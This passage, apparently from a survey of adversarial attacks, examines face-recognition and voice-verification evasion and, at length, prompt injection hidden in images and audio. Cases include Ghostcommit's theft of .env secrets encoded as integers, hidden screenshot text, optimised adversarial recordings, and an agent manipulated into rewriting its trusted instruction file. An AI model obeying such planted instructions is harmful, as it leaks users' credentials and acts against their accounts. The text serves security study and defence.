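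Some researchers are sceptical of an attack that Komkov and Petiushko published in 2021, in which a printed sticker on a hat stops a face recognition system from identifying the wearer. It worked much less well on models other than the one it was designed for. An operator could also crop the sticker out of the picture, vary the match threshold or have a person check the images. A strange sticker on a hat may also draw attention to the wearer.

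The hat stops a system from matching its wearer's face, so it doesn't help someone log in as another person. It could help someone avoid being matched to a watch list, though sunglasses and a face mask might work as well. Attracting attention is less of a problem when nobody is watching the cameras. If software scans thousands of faces in a railway station and alerts staff only when it finds a match, staff may never see the hat.

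The third case is an attack on speaker verification that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. They computed a single sound that the attacker plays while speaking, which makes the system accept the attacker's voice as somebody else's. The system asked for a random phrase, which normally defeats a recording of the real customer, but the attacker could say any phrase while the sound played. Raff and colleagues object that the attack seems to need a room of known size and contents, with the speaker at a fixed distance from the microphone. To guard against it, they would also accept only registered devices, such as a specific phone number.

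The objection about the room is fair, but it matters less now that voice-cloning software can speak a random phrase in a customer's voice without any perturbation. This makes the registered device more important. A phone number is a weak way to identify the device because callers can fake their numbers. A key stored on the customer's phone would be harder to fake.

A second check of this kind can help a great deal if the operator limits the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker can fool the voice check 30% of the time and the device check 1% of the time. If the two are independent, 0.3% of attempts pass both, which gives the attacker a 1.5% chance of success in five attempts but 59% in 300. The checks are not independent if malicious software on the customer's phone can both replace the microphone signal and use the key. An attacker with many stolen identities can also get around a limit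 on each account, since five attempts on each of 1,000 accounts would open about 15 of them. The operator therefore needs to look for repeated failures from the same device or network as well as on the same account.

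## Images and sounds that give instructions to AI assistants

An AI assistant follows instructions in ordinary language and often has tools for sending mail, running programs or browsing the web. An attacker who can get an instruction to it may therefore be able to choose what it does, whereas fooling a content filter or an identity check produces only one wrong decision. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that a model processes for its user. Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, according to *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), and other researchers soon extended it from text to pictures and sound.

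### Why a model can take content for a command

A multimodal model joins the list of numbers from its image or audio encoder to a similar list for the user's words. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, describe a simple design of this kind, which amounts to

y = D( E(x) ‖ V(v) )

Here x is the user's typed request, E turns it into numbers, v is the picture, V is the image encoder, ‖ joins the two lists of numbers end to end, and D is the language model that writes the answer y. D receives a single sequence. Software can add markers to show which part came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give those parts different authority. But this is only a learned tendency, and any part of the sequence can still affect any part of the answer. A database, by contrast, can keep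 a command and a customer's name in separate fields so that it never runs the name as a command.

Images also often arrive in a trusted position, such as the user's turn. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models with images placed there, which is where the official format puts uploads. They expect the attack to work less well with images that a tool returns, because developers train models to give tool output less authority, but they did not test this.

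In the web-page test by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, agents that read the hidden text usually did not act on it. But an attacker can trigger an action without convincing the model that the task is legitimate. A model calls a tool by writing a short piece of text in a fixed format, with the tool's name and settings, and ordinary software then runs the tool. If an attacker can get the model to output that text, the software will carry out the action.

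### From a planted picture to a stolen password

Ghostcommit, an attack on coding agents that became public in July 2026, shows the whole sequence. The ASSET Research Group demonstrated it, and Digital Trends' *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* names the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga.

In the Ghostcommit attack, the attacker proposes a change to a software project. The change includes a picture and a file called AGENTS.md, where projects keep working conventions for coding agents. According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, AGENTS.md contains only an instruction to "derive a build constant" from the picture, and the harmful instruction is in the picture. When the researchers wrote the same instruction as plain text, two automated code reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately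 flagged it as a serious problem. The attacker splits the instruction between the two files to try to get past such reviewers.

After the project accepts the change, nothing happens until a developer asks a coding agent for routine code. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the agent then reads the conventions, opens the picture and follows the instruction in it. It reads the project's .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys, and writes the contents into a new source file as a list of whole numbers. "KEY", for example, would become 75, 69, 89. Programs that scan code for leaked passwords do not convert such lists back into text, so they do not detect the leak. Once the developer publishes the code, the attacker decodes the numbers.

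Each tool call in this sequence is normal for a coding agent, which routinely reads and writes files. The developer asked for something harmless and never saw the attacker's request. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) notes that this was a proof of concept. The attack has an obvious weak point because someone has to accept the change first, and a careful human reviewer might well ask why a build constant should come from a picture.

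### Readable instructions

Ghostcommit depends on the model's ability to read, which early multimodal models largely lacked. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues added written instructions to pictures and spoken instructions to recordings, but two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, did not follow them. Commercial assistants were already more exposed. That year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard*, which *Unbridled Icarus* (2024), a survey of attacks through images, lists among the early reports.

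A model can read text that people may not notice. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published by the browser company Brave in October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in pictures as faint light blue text on a yellow background. They tested Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant answers questions about screenshots. When a user took a screenshot of a page with such a picture, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the language model without separating it from the user's question. The hidden instructions could then make the assistant use its browser tools for the attacker. Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1 and published it 20 days later. Brave demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate, and it was planning a competing product. However, the attack is simple enough for others to check.

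The security company DeepKeep makes a similar claim about coding assistants. According to IT-Online, its attack, InkJect, puts white text on a white background in an image in a public code repository. In one test, a developer asked for a basic website information page, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. DeepKeep found that when it slanted or distorted the text, the model could still read it but text-recognition scanners could not. It named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable and said that success varied between them, but it gave no success rates in its announcement. DeepKeep also sells protection against such attacks, so its claim needs independent testing.

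Repeat-After-Me provides the best measurements of readable instructions so far. Chen, Tsai and colleagues added one line of text to the top of 100 scanned documents, each accompanied by an ordinary question from a user. The attacker wanted the model to call an unrelated tool, which the developer's instructions allowed only if the user's request explicitly required it. An attempt counted as a success only if the model produced a working call with exactly the attacker's tool and settings.

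Describing the task in words rarely worked. The researchers then tried "Begin your response with:" followed by the exact call, which lets the model write the call first and still answer the user's question afterward. Finally, they had a language model write 32 variants of the line at a time, many based on phrasings that had worked before. They tried each variant on the target, had a judge model score the responses, and used the best variant to start the next round. They allowed up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries, per document.

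| Model | Task described in words | Exact call shown, one attempt | Up to 1,600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 85% |

Successful attacks took a median of 12 rounds (roughly 380 queries) on GPT-5.5 and 17 rounds (roughly 540 queries) on Opus 4.7, so whether either model looks safe depends on how long the attacker keeps trying.

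An attacker who plants a picture for a stranger can't test it on the stranger's request beforehand. To simulate this, Chen, Tsai and colleagues moved the successful lines to other documents with other questions. The lines still worked on 30% of documents with GPT-5.5 and 56% with Gemini, so attackers can practise on their own accounts. They may not even need to practise on the same model, since lines developed against Opus 4.7 succeeded on 20% of documents with GPT-5.5 and 39% with Gemini.

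The text was visible, however. When the researchers faded the strip behind it to nearly match the page, success on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fell to zero, although Gemini still followed the instruction in 77% of cases. Very small text was also much less effective on the first two models. This casts some doubt on how well InkJect's white-on-white text would work on newer OpenAI and Anthropic models. But InkJect asked a model that was already writing code to write more, which is easier to present as part of the task than an unrelated tool call. Other methods, such as the scaling attacks described earlier, can also hide text from people without making it faint for the model.

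In another test, the developer's instructions contained invented personal details and told the model not to reveal them. The attack extracted a chosen detail in 90% of cases from Opus 4.7 and in 99% from the other two commercial models. Such leaks are more serious when the attacker can read the reply, as with a bot in a public chat channel. When the picture is planted in a document, the reply goes to the user, who may already know the details.

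### Signs that a robot obeys

Readable instructions can also reach a model through a camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for command hijacking against embodied AI, describes an attack on robots and vehicles that use a multimodal model to decide what to do. The attacker puts up a sign whose wording the model is likely to take as an order. The researchers used another model to search for effective wordings and tested them on systems for emergency drone landing, autonomous driving and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle.

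A written command works when the model reads the sign correctly, unlike the stop-sign stickers described earlier, which have to make a model misidentify what it sees. The attacker needs only lettering large enough to read, rather than a fine pattern that a camera might blur, and can improve the wording without knowing the model's parameters. The drawback is that people can read the sign too, although a passer-by may think it is a prank.

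The risk depends on the vehicle's design. A car that uses a camera only to recognise a fixed list of traffic signs cannot follow a written instruction. If a multimodal model plans the route, the instruction can affect the plan, but the rest of the system determines whether the vehicle acts on it. For example, a separate collision-avoidance system could stop a car from driving into a pedestrian but probably wouldn't prevent a wrong turn.

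### Instructions with no readable text

An attacker who has the model's parameters can put an instruction into a picture or sound without using words. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this after plain writing failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT, using the gradient method described earlier to make the model produce a sentence they chose. In one example, PandaGPT answered a question about a recording with a phishing message.

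The researchers also found a way to control the rest of the conversation. They made the model's first reply include a sentence such as "I will always follow instruction:", followed by the attacker's instruction. A chatbot receives the earlier conversation again each time the user writes, so the model kept receiving the instruction and followed it in later answers. One picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate. The model could still answer questions about the picture, which would make the attack harder to notice, although the user could see the instruction in the first reply.

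Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave individual examples rather than measurements. They knew the models' parameters and set no limit on the size of the changes, some of which looked like image-processing faults. Bailey, Ong and colleagues developed the approach in *Image Hijacks* the same year. Chen, Tsai and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that optimised images could make a model with known parameters write a chosen string, leak the text it had received or behave as if it had been given a particular written prompt.

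An agent that operates a computer can also be attacked through what is on the screen, because it takes regular screenshots. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) computed malicious image patches to do this. A patch covers only part of the screen, such as a section of the desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, and the rest of the screen can contain anything. The attacker therefore uses the loss given earlier for text-writing models, with the text of the harmful action as the target, adds it up over many requests and screens, and changes only the pixels in the patch. The researchers found patches that worked across requests and screen layouts and took over agents during harmless tasks. The picture only has to be on the screen, so a user would not have to upload it or ask about it. But this attack also relied on knowing the model's parameters.

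Transfer attacks could remove that requirement, and the earlier results show that they can often change how commercial models describe a picture. Triggering tool calls is harder. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried three ways of computing a perturbation on open models and using it against commercial ones. Two never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the change, and the third had a success rate of at most 10% for tool calls.

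Forcing a model to write an exact text is probably harder than fooling a classifier because the model has far more possible outputs. A classifier with 1,000 classes can give 1,000 answers, but a model with a vocabulary of N tokens can write N^L different texts of length L. An attacker who wants the model to misdescribe a picture may need only approximate wording, whereas one wrong character can stop a tool call from working.

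The researchers had an interest in showing that their own attack was better, and a future transfer method may succeed where these three failed. For now, though, written instructions are a more practical attack on commercial models than computed perturbations. The reverse was true in 2023, because models couldn't yet read the instructions well. Computed perturbations remain a serious threat to anyone who runs an open model or a model closely related to one.

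### AudioHijack

The most thorough test of computed instructions is AudioHijack, published in April 2026. It is the audio attack by Chen and colleagues (not the group behind Repeat-After-Me) that disguises its perturbation as echo. The attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can alter a recording, such as a podcast or one participant's voice in an online meeting, but doesn't know what the user will ask about it.

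Like Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the researchers made the model write the instruction into its own reply. They minimised

L = L₁ + α · L₂ + β · max(κ − W, 0)

L₁, averaged over many sample requests, is low when the model is likely to give the attacker's reply. L₂ is low when the altered recording resembles the original with natural echo. W measures how much attention, or weight, the model gives the recording as it writes each token of its reply. If W falls below a chosen level κ, the last term increases the loss. The researchers added this term because, in failed attacks, the model's attention tended to shift from the recording to the user's request. α and β set the relative importance of the terms.

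Some of the models also turn each short piece of sound into a code by choosing the nearest entry in a fixed list. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient gives no information about how to alter the sound. To get around this, Chen and colleagues kept the exact choice when they ran the model, but used a smooth mixture of entries to calculate the gradient.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models that process sound directly. They computed each 15-second altered recording using 100 sample requests and tested it with 100 others, some typed and some spoken. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 94% for the five kinds of misbehaviour that did not involve tools, such as refusing to help, stating false facts or giving a phishing link. The attack worked on every model, but its success rates on SpeechGPT were only 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute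 this to SpeechGPT's list of only 1,000 sound codes, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to alter its input. Two similar models with more than 16,300 codes were much easier to control.

The best-known result, a 79% to 96% success rate at making models misuse tools, comes from only three of the 13 models, because the others cannot use tools. The researchers gave these three web search, a file downloader, a calendar and email. In some tests the attacker wanted the model to reply with the exact tool call, and in others with a sentence agreeing to the task.

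| What the recording made the model do | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web, exact call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web, sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file, exact call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file, sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar and email it, sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The 79% and 96% are averages across the three models for the hardest and easiest tasks. Exact calls mostly worked at least as well as sentences, which fits the results of Repeat-After-Me. The calendar task needed two calls, and the attacker couldn't write the second in advance because it had to contain the user's appointments. Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, though no software required it to. The attack succeeded against it 59% of the time,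 the lowest rate in the table but still high for an attack that sends someone's calendar to a stranger.

Training each recording on many requests made it much more reliable with new ones. On Voxtral-Mini, recordings computed for many requests succeeded with new requests at least 77% of the time, compared with between 18% and 65% for recordings computed for a single pair. Adding the attention term improved the results further. The attack also worked, though less reliably, when only a small part of a long recording was altered. In a test on the smallest model, altering 15 seconds succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. That test only tried to make the model say it could not hear the recording, so the figures may not apply to tool calls.

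It is less certain how well the echo hides the attack. The researchers judged sound quality with computed measures and ran no listening tests. They also compared the altered recordings with versions of the originals that already had echo, so good scores do not show that a listener would overlook the echo itself. An echo would raise little suspicion in a meeting recording, but it might sound suspicious in a studio podcast.

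### Tests on commercial voice agents

Chen and colleagues then tried their recordings on three commercial models, one offered through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and two by Mistral. The recordings caused unauthorised tool use in 58% of tests on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini and 41% on its larger Voxtral-Small. The researchers did not know how the services presented tools to the models, so these results are more realistic than those on the open models.

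The attacker still had a large advantage, because two of the services ran versions of open models that the researchers had used to compute the recordings. On Voxtral-Small, which has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model, the attack produced a phishing link only 14% of the time, and a link has to be exact to work. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about assistants from companies that publish no related model.

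The rates also somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice, because for each misbehaviour the researchers chose 50 tests that had already succeeded on the local model. Each test paired a recording with a particular user request. A real attacker would also choose recordings that worked locally, but couldn't choose what the user asks. The researchers reported the problem to both companies.

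Warning the model with a prompt that explained the attack and gave examples reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of normal replies. A detector that examined the model's attention found 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attackers tried to evade the detector by making their recordings draw less of the model's attention, it found 69%, and the attacks' success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. Such a detector needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model through the internet usually cannot install one itself.

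### Injection rates for current models

Developers now publish test results for indirect prompt injection, and the success rates depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's published account of its safety tests. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

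| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The reported rate is slightly lower, at 2.0%, which suggests that no attempt works in some cases. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives 7%, compared with the reported 5.5%. Extending these figures to hundreds of attempts would be unwise, because an attacker who learns from each response can improve, as the jump from 6% to 47% on GPT-5.5 in Repeat-After-Me shows.

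Anthropic chose and ran this comparison, and its own models took the first four places, but a public contest supports the same conclusion. In Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent both took a harmful action and concealed it from the user, so the rate for harmful actions alone may have been higher.

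Both sets of figures are for indirect prompt injection in general, so they are only a rough guide to pictures and sound. Many defences examine text but, as *Walking the Embedding Space* points out, do not check the pixels of an accompanying image, so a good result on planted text may not carry over to planted pictures. A bad result may not carry over either, since models sometimes describe writing in an image when they would follow the same words in a message.

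### Why permissions determine the damage

A hijacked assistant can do only what its tools and accounts allow. If it can only describe pictures, the worst result is a false or offensive answer, or a harmful link that the user might open. If it can also read private files and send messages, an attacker can use the same picture to steal those files. If a planted picture reaches 50,000 assistants and hijacks 0.2% of them, 100 users are affected. Depending on what their assistants can access, they may get a wrong caption or have their email stolen.

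Browser assistants often have very broad permissions. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. Chaikin and Sahib point out that this protection is useless against a hijacked assistant, which acts with the user's logins on every site, so the attacker needs no password. A comment on a discussion site could direct the assistant to the user's email, bank or work accounts.

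Combinations of permissions matter more than any single one. Ghostcommit needed an agent that could read the password file and write new code, and a developer who would publish that code. The calendar attack in AudioHijack needed access to both the calendar and email. An assistant that can read appointments but can't contact anyone has no direct way to leak them. One that can send email but can't read private data can still send spam or fraudulent messages in the user's name.

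An agent's ability to change its own settings is especially dangerous. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, loads several files into its main instructions each time it starts, including one called TOOLS.md. Chen, Tsai and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw bot in a channel on the chat service Discord, where a stranger could send it messages and pictures. OpenClaw wraps such messages in warnings not to follow instructions inside them. The attacker tried to make the bot overwrite one of its instruction files without posting anything in the channel.

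With text alone, the attack never worked on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after long optimisation. With a text message and an optimised picture together, it succeeded in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini. The researchers then tried one picture and message on a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini. The agent added the attacker's sentence to TOOLS.md, a file it treats as trusted instructions. When the attacker then asked it to download and run a program, it did so without the usual security prompts. The attacker could then delete the original messages, and the agent would still use the altered file each time it started, until someone noticed the change.

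## How often such attacks happen outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, and many people who defend real systems doubt that criminals would go to the same trouble. They accept that the attacks work, but argue that someone who wants to get past a machine-learning system nearly always has an easier way to do it, so operators should deal with other problems first.

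### What phishers did in one month

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the best-known statement of this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022, and found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In a talk in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. A keyword search is a weak test, though, because someone who reports a failed filter may not know why it failed.

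Their next test was better and dealt directly with images. A security company let them examine the logs of its detector for phishing pages, which imitate genuine sites to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to identify logos, compare a page's appearance with real sites and look for login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers considered only the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, and started with 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and left for human analysts.

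Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 screenshots to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others were unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo. Among the 100, the phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, cropped the logo or other content in 20 and left out the company's name in 16. Some pages had misspelled words such as "Passwrd". None of these tricks requires knowledge of the model, and many are decades-old ways to stop software from reading the text in a picture.

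Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how a particular page was made without asking the attacker. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A good adversarial example makes a model confidently wrong, so it would have passed as harmless and never reached an analyst. The study of pornographic advertising described earlier helps fill this gap, because it found only crude changes even in pictures that had passed all its detectors. Together, the two studies are much stronger evidence than the database search.

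### Getting past a whole system

Attackers also face more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include a Meta employee, describe four layers that protect Facebook from spam. The first looks for scripts and bots, so it blocks anyone who sends many queries in a short time. The second checks whether an account is fake or stolen. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth analyses the content, using the kind of nudity or hate-speech classifier that academic attacks usually target. Blocked spammers normally can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

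This makes a query attack much harder than against a classifier that returns a score. But the description gives no figures for how much spam gets through, and the first three layers mainly help against people who post a lot. Someone with an old account who posts one altered picture looks like an ordinary member until the picture reaches the content classifier.

A 2021 contest gives some idea of the human work involved. Entrants had to edit the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, until all seven detectors gave each page a less than 10% probability of being phishing. They could submit as many pages as they liked, but the ranking favoured teams that used fewer queries. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

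The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build a copy of the detectors. When they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred queries, they dropped that plan and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. They finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did. The third-placed team, a single person, finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries, as researchers usually do, misses the time and expertise an attack takes.

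The contest is weaker evidence of whether criminals would use gradients. Its scoring discouraged methods that need many queries, but a criminal with plenty of accounts may not care how many queries an attack takes. The fourth team also fooled all the detectors, with an attack that seems to have been automated and probably took little human effort.

In an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common pattern, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritize this threat when many more common attacks already get past its detectors.

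*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptical view for systems that look for intruders in network traffic. The argument is stronger there than for pictures, because an attacker can change network traffic only in limited ways but can set every pixel of an uploaded picture.

### How much access outsiders have

Whether an attack is possible also depends on what access the operator gives outsiders. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for a white-box attack. Another 34.6% described one where an outsider could submit inputs, which is enough for a black-box attack, but could not obtain the model.

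They then compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

| Number of queries | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% of participants did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they really can. The figures only partly support this, because about 44% of the systems accept some queries, and more than half of those accept at least 1,000, enough for 10 of the 11 attacks.

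The 4.1% may also understate the risk. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a surrogate that closely resembles the target.

The survey covered AI of every kind, much of it with small inputs unlike images, and excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT. We can therefore learn little from it about AI assistants. Grosse and colleagues add that it covers only the access that practitioners know about, so the real threat may be greater. The survey measured opportunities for attack but not how often anyone takes them.

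### Eight supposedly real cases

Raff and colleagues looked at cases that others had called real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and the rest from well-known papers. They left out cases that lacked details or in which people had misled a system without using machine learning. For each of the remaining eight, they asked whether the attack would serve a real attacker's purpose, whether something easier would work, whether ordinary security measures would stop it, and whether anyone had done it with malicious intent.

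The tax-office fraud, the hat and the speaker-verification attack described earlier were three of the eight. The others had little to do with altered media:

- Researchers found text in the antivirus program Cylance that marked files as safe, and could add it to malicious files to get them accepted.
- Others built a surrogate for the spam filter of the company Proofpoint from information that the filter left in emails. The company's other checks still worked.
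- Researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages by collecting its answers.
- A badly configured server exposed a face recognition company's code and training data, which could have made white-box attacks possible.
- Google accused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of copying its results, which Microsoft denied.

Only the tax fraud was a clear crime with known losses, and the criminals used deepfakes rather than perturbations. The review therefore supports the claim that people use the phrase "real-world attack" too loosely. It gives less support to the idea that attackers always have an easier option, because Raff and colleagues listed that objection for only one of the eight cases, the hat. Their medical example supports the idea better, since someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could get the same result by editing the patient's record.

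Raff and colleagues also judge black-box attacks partly by the modest transfer rates that Richards and colleagues measured in 2021. Later transfer attacks on commercial multimodal models succeeded far more often, so this part of their argument is now weaker for operators who use such models. Raff and colleagues predict that adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security. They advise governments, banks and model suppliers to prepare now.

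### What the records miss

A successful attack on a filter often goes unreported because the forbidden picture stays up and the operator sees an ordinary mistake or nothing. If operators noticed one attack in ten, worked out the cause of one in ten of those, and published one in ten of the cases they understood, each attack would have a 0.1% chance of reaching a public database. After 1,000 attacks, there would still be a 37% chance that the database contained none.

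This explains why a lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common. The phishing and advertising studies are more useful because the researchers examined the material itself instead of relying on reports.

The dispute is also partly about the definition of "adversarial example". In the broad sense, a blurred logo on a phishing page is one, so Apruzzese and colleagues found many adversarial examples in a single month. They found no sign that attackers had used gradients to make them. The distinction matters when an operator chooses a defence, since a model trained to resist tiny changes to pixels may still fail when a phisher crops the logo.

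More systematic attacks don't need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the sceptics by pointing out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, much as Square Attack does with images.

### Planted instructions

Instructions for AI assistants are harder for the sceptics to dismiss, because writing a sentence takes no more effort than blurring a logo. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding such instructions hidden in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. They were written in white or very small type and directed AI tools to give the paper a good review. Software can extract the words from a document whatever their colour, so this was an attack through text rather than through an image. The discovery did not show that the instructions had changed any review.

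Planted instructions often fail. In *AgentDyn* (2026), three standard ways of wording an instruction succeeded in at most 5% of cases against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Instructions that the researchers wrote for each situation succeeded in 2% to 6%. *AgentDyn* suggests that attacks currently lag behind defences. But it tried only a few handwritten attacks, and Repeat-After-Me showed how much an automated search can improve an instruction. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker if many agents visit the page containing the instruction.

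There is less evidence of attacks through pictures and sound. Researchers made the pictures used in Ghostcommit, the attack on Comet and the scaling attack on Gemini, and the recordings used in AudioHijack. These demonstrations show that the method works on products people use, but not that criminals have adopted it. Criminals may see no reason to while plain text on a web page reaches the same assistants. That could change if developers get better at screening text and leave pictures unchecked.

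### Whether AI makes attacks cheaper

Berlin's argument depends on the price of building a tool, and AI agents can now do much of that work. In a made-up example, a criminal gains $20 for each phishing page that gets past a detector. Blurring the logo costs 10 cents and works 20% of the time, so it earns $3.90 per page on average. A computed perturbation works 60% of the time and earns $12, but the criminal first has to spend $200 on a tool. The extra $8.10 per page covers that expense after 25 pages, or after three if an AI agent can build the tool for $20.

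If blurring also worked 60% of the time, even the $20 tool would need 200 pages to pay for itself. Cheaper tools therefore matter most where defenders have already stopped crude methods.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples unaided. They searched 612,495 research papers for defences that protect image classifiers. Most of the code they found no longer ran, but they got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 easier ones from a self-study course. The model received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to write a program that altered the pictures within a set limit, such as 8/255 for colour photographs. A defence counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

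The researchers split the work into four steps. Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31, obtained a gradient for 22, carried out a single-step attack on 13 and completed the full attack on 11, or 21%. It mostly failed at the programming, before the attack itself began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. Better programming skills should remove many of these obstacles.

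The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. Carlini's public collection of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers only older models, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

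Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to attack the research defences cost $0.51 per defence. The model broke 13% of them, so the fees came to about $4 for each defence broken. Human experts used to do this work and publish the results.

AI agents can improve attack methods as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help developed white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

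Both projects gave the agents full access to the target, which few outsiders have, according to the survey by Grosse and colleagues. They show that expertise is becoming easier to get for someone who attacks a public model. The automated rewriting in Repeat-After-Me is a more realistic example of an attack on a commercial service, because it needed only the model's answers. None of this work measures how many criminals use such tools.

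### Documented use and demonstrations

The public evidence differs a good deal between types of attack:

| Attack | Strongest evidence of use |
|---|---|
| Crude changes to pictures | Advertisers of pornography and phishers used them, with some success |
| Deepfakes in an identity check | Criminals stole $77 million from a tax office |
| Malformed picture files | Attackers exploited the WebP flaw before Google fixed it in 2023 |
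| Instructions hidden in text | Nikkei found them in research papers; their effect is unknown |
| Instructions in pictures or sound | Researchers demonstrated them on commercial products |
| Computed perturbations | Researchers demonstrated them on commercial services |
| Stickers, ultrasound and lasers | Researchers demonstrated them on cars, phones and smart speakers |

The last three rows may be incomplete, since attackers have no reason to publish what works and companies often keep incidents private. Even where malicious use is certain, nobody can calculate how common it is from these records, because they cover only the cases that were discovered, not the total number of attempts. The platforms have better data but seldom release it.

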